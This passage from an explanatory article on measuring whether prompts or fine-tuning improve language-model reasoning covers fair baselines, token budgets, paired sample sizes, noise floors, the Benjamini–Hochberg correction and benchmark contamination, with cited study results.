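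Training can also teach a model when a shortcut applies. Each example rewards the right answer to a particular case, so the model can learn to use base rates in one situation and ignore an irrelevant number in another. A general warning doesn't include these distinctions unless someone writes them in.

For the same reason, training can introduce unintended biases. Zheng fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini on made-up financial news. In the investment game, the copy trained on positive stories chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on negative stories. Neither set of stories contained any information about that stock.

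Training on restaurant reviews had a similar but smaller effect. The model chose the stock 51% of the time after training on positive reviews, compared with 42% after negative ones. A developer who fine-tuned a model to write cheerful reviews would have little reason to check whether the training had also made it choose riskier investments.

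## How can one tell whether a prompt or a training run has improved reasoning?

A fair test compares the new prompt or trained model with a strong alternative, on questions that were not used to develop it, and uses enough questions to tell a real gain from luck. Many published gains come from tests that fail at least one of these conditions. Suppose a model using a university's current prompt makes the right recommendation for 70% of students, and the university would switch to a new prompt that raised this to 74%.

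### Start with a plain prompt and equal budgets

The control prompt should contain little more than the question and the answer format, as in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting study. The new prompt should add only one idea to it. If it adds a role, worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning at once, a 4-point gain could come from any of them, and one of them might be lowering the score.

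Both prompts also need the same limit on response length, and it must be high. A low limit penalizes whichever prompt produces longer reasoning, because some responses stop before they reach an answer. With responses limited to 2,048 tokens, one model in *RCCM* (2026) scored higher with one prompt than with another, by 18.3 points in one comparison and 23.3 in a second. With a limit of 4,096, the gaps were 11.7 and 8.3 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction.

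A prompt that produces longer responses also costs more to use. If the new prompt takes 1,500 tokens per question and the control takes 500, the university could get three answers from the control prompt and use the most common one. The new prompt should also beat this method. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made this kind of comparison for Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticizes its own attempts and tries again. With the same number of tokens, both did worse than repeated sampling on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

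Researchers should report how many tokens a model uses as well as the token limit. At a medium reasoning setting, the models in *ReasonLab* (2026) averaged 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the limit.

### Change the wording but keep the facts

The next step is to write each case in several framings and count the cases that the model gets right in all of them, because the average score doesn't show this number. If a model is right on 90% of cases in each of eight framings, its average score is 90%. The share of cases it gets right in all eight is also 90% if its errors all fall on the same cases, but it is 43% ($0.9^8$) if the errors are independent and 20% if no two fall on the same case.

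The framings must also describe the same decision. In the dropout problem, supporting the student makes sense if the risk of dropping out is above 9.1%. The insurance version has the same threshold because it charges 100 to cover a loss of 1,100. If someone wrote 1,000 by mistake, the threshold would rise to 10%, and a model that put the risk at 9.5% would be right to support the student and decline the insurance. Yamin and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by recalculating the threshold from the numbers in every finished prompt.

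### Score the answer without the explanation

The model should put its answer in a fixed place, such as a final line, so that a program can score the answer alone. A grader that also reads the explanation may reward a response for being longer or more polished.

Researchers should decide in advance how to count missing answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. With a new prompt that tells it to skip questions when unsure, it answers 60 and gets 48 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 80%, but it gives 22 fewer right answers. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts allowed models to abstain and produced only 238 usable forecasts out of a possible 400. Comparing two prompts only on the questions answered under both removes the advantage of skipping hard ones, but the number of missing answers still matters to a user.

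The answer key needs checking too. Vaugrante and colleagues found ambiguous and incorrect questions in the tests they examined, and punctuation problems in 10.9% of CommonsenseQA questions.

### Measure coherence and accuracy separately

Given the losses in the dropout problem, a model that puts every student's risk of dropping out at 5% and always recommends doing nothing makes no coherence errors, even if 15% of the students later drop out. One can find the mistake only by comparing the model's estimates with what happened to the students.

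Measuring coherence has a complication of its own. A model's estimates vary from one attempt to the next, so some change will appear after it sees the costs even if the costs have no effect on it. Yamin and colleagues calculate how large a change to expect from this variation alone, which they call the *sampling-noise floor*. They compare the average of five estimates made before the model sees the costs with one estimate made afterwards. If $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of a single estimate before and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviation after, then

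$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, the floor is 8.7 points. A measured change of 9 points would be almost entirely noise. A measured change of 20 points would leave $\sqrt{20^2 - 8.7^2}$, or about 18 points, once the noise is removed, because independent sources of variation add as squares. The standard deviations were estimated by asking the same questions more than once. The floor is only approximate because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread, whereas models often repeat the same round numbers.

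A simpler check, which works for any score, is to run the control prompt twice and compare the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind. If two runs of the same prompt differ by 3 points, a 3-point gain from a new prompt is weak evidence that it works.

### Decide how many questions to ask

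The number of questions needed depends mainly on the size of the gain. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain while using the usual 5% significance level. If the two prompts have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of questions required is

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is higher when the two prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. If the university gives each prompt a different set of questions, $\rho$ is zero, and detecting a rise from 70% to 74% takes about 1,970 questions per prompt. If it gives both prompts the same questions and the correlation is 0.5, about 990 are enough. Pairing helps because neither prompt can look better just by getting easier questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this formula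 to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

Many tests of reasoning are small. The 2024 AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine models' scores on small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs. It recommends at least ten runs on tests of this size.

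Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers on its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, and without pairing the two models' results by problem, their scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

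But repeated runs can't make up for having too few different questions. If the university writes 250 cases, each in eight framings, it gets 2,000 answers that are not independent. If answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 2,000 is about as precise as the average of 444 independent answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for this by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each question together, then recalculates the gain. It repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the gain varies.

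The choice of wording and grader adds further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Collecting more answers makes this worse, because the error bars shrink while the result still depends on one wording and one grader.

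*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out basic statistical methods for testing language models, and *evalci* (2026) provides software for paired comparisons, related questions and multiple tests.

### Count every prompt you tried

If tests are independent and a useless prompt has a 5% chance of appearing to help, then 37 useless prompts have an 85% chance ($1 - 0.95^{37}$) of producing at least one false success. Someone who tries 37 prompts and reports only the best will therefore usually report an improvement, even if none of the prompts helps.

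The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the share of false findings among the results that researchers call significant. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit. With 37 tests and a 5% level, the limit is 1/37 of 0.05 for the smallest, 2/37 of 0.05 for the next, and so on. They then find the largest p-value that is within its limit, and count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The table shows this correction applied to the simpler of Schoenegger and colleagues' two analyses.

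| Rank | Prompt | Effect on forecasts | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose five answers and select one | Worse | <0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | Out of 100 similar cases, how many? | Better | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | Start from the historical frequency | Better | 0.003 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | Use Bayesian reasoning | Worse | 0.005 | 0.0054 |
| 5 | State a general principle first | Better | 0.005 | 0.0068 |
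| 6 | Reason step by step | Better | 0.015 | 0.0081 |

The sixth p-value and all later ones exceed their limits, so five results remain significant. Without the correction, eleven prompts would have passed the 5% test, nine of them apparent improvements. The correction can't fix other problems with an analysis. This one, for example, treats related forecasts as independent evidence.

The best prompt's measured gain also needs correcting, because part of its score is usually due to luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested 36 alternatives to a prompt for detecting toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its performance on comments mentioning the identity group, such as a race or religion, that it handled worst. The best alternative improved this score by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the original, the best would still have appeared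 to gain 2.7 points on average.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that using the same questions for both inflated scores by about 1 to 3 points on average, compared with a reference based on held-out questions. An error of that size could account for much of the 4-point gain the university is looking for.

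A gain on new questions may still apply to only one model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped Gemma 3 12B on the group where it had originally done worst. None of those gains held up on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of these models significantly worse. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a demanding test in which researchers publish their exact prompt and then try it on the next suitable model to be released, so they can't have adjusted the prompt to suit that model.

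### Extra checks for a trained model

A trained model may have memorized its examples, so the test needs to include subjects and problem structures that were absent from training, as in Yamin and colleagues' experiments with new subjects and framings. For familiar subjects, the researchers put all the prompts about a given case in either the training set or the test set. Each case appeared in 80 prompts, so if they had put a random 80% of the prompts into training, the model would have already seen a typical test case about 64 times.

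Training data can also contain the test questions, or developers can adjust their methods until their models do well on a familiar test. Newer questions help to detect both problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. On the 2024 problems, LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% and its base model scored 20.7%. On the 2025 problems, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model scored 8.7%. Several other models trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern.

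Supervised fine-tuning on stronger models' reasoning held up better. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on the 2024 problems and 18.7 on the 2025 ones.

Training can also seem to improve reasoning more than it did if the original model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025 and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than other evaluations did. In some cases, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in other evaluations. One of the papers reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Karan and Du raised the same model's score on this test by 19.4 points just by lowering the temperature setting.

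Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores from different studies, so better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. To settle the question, researchers need to run both models under the same conditions, with suitable temperature settings, a token limit that lets them finish their answers, and a scoring program that recognizes correct answers in either model's format.

The original model should also get the best prompt that researchers can find, chosen using questions separate from the test. Suppose it scores 60% with the plain prompt and 74% with the best one, and the trained model scores 76%. Training then looks like a 16-point improvement over the plain prompt, but it adds only 2 points over the best one. Confirming a gain that small would take about 7,300 questions per model if each model answered a different set.
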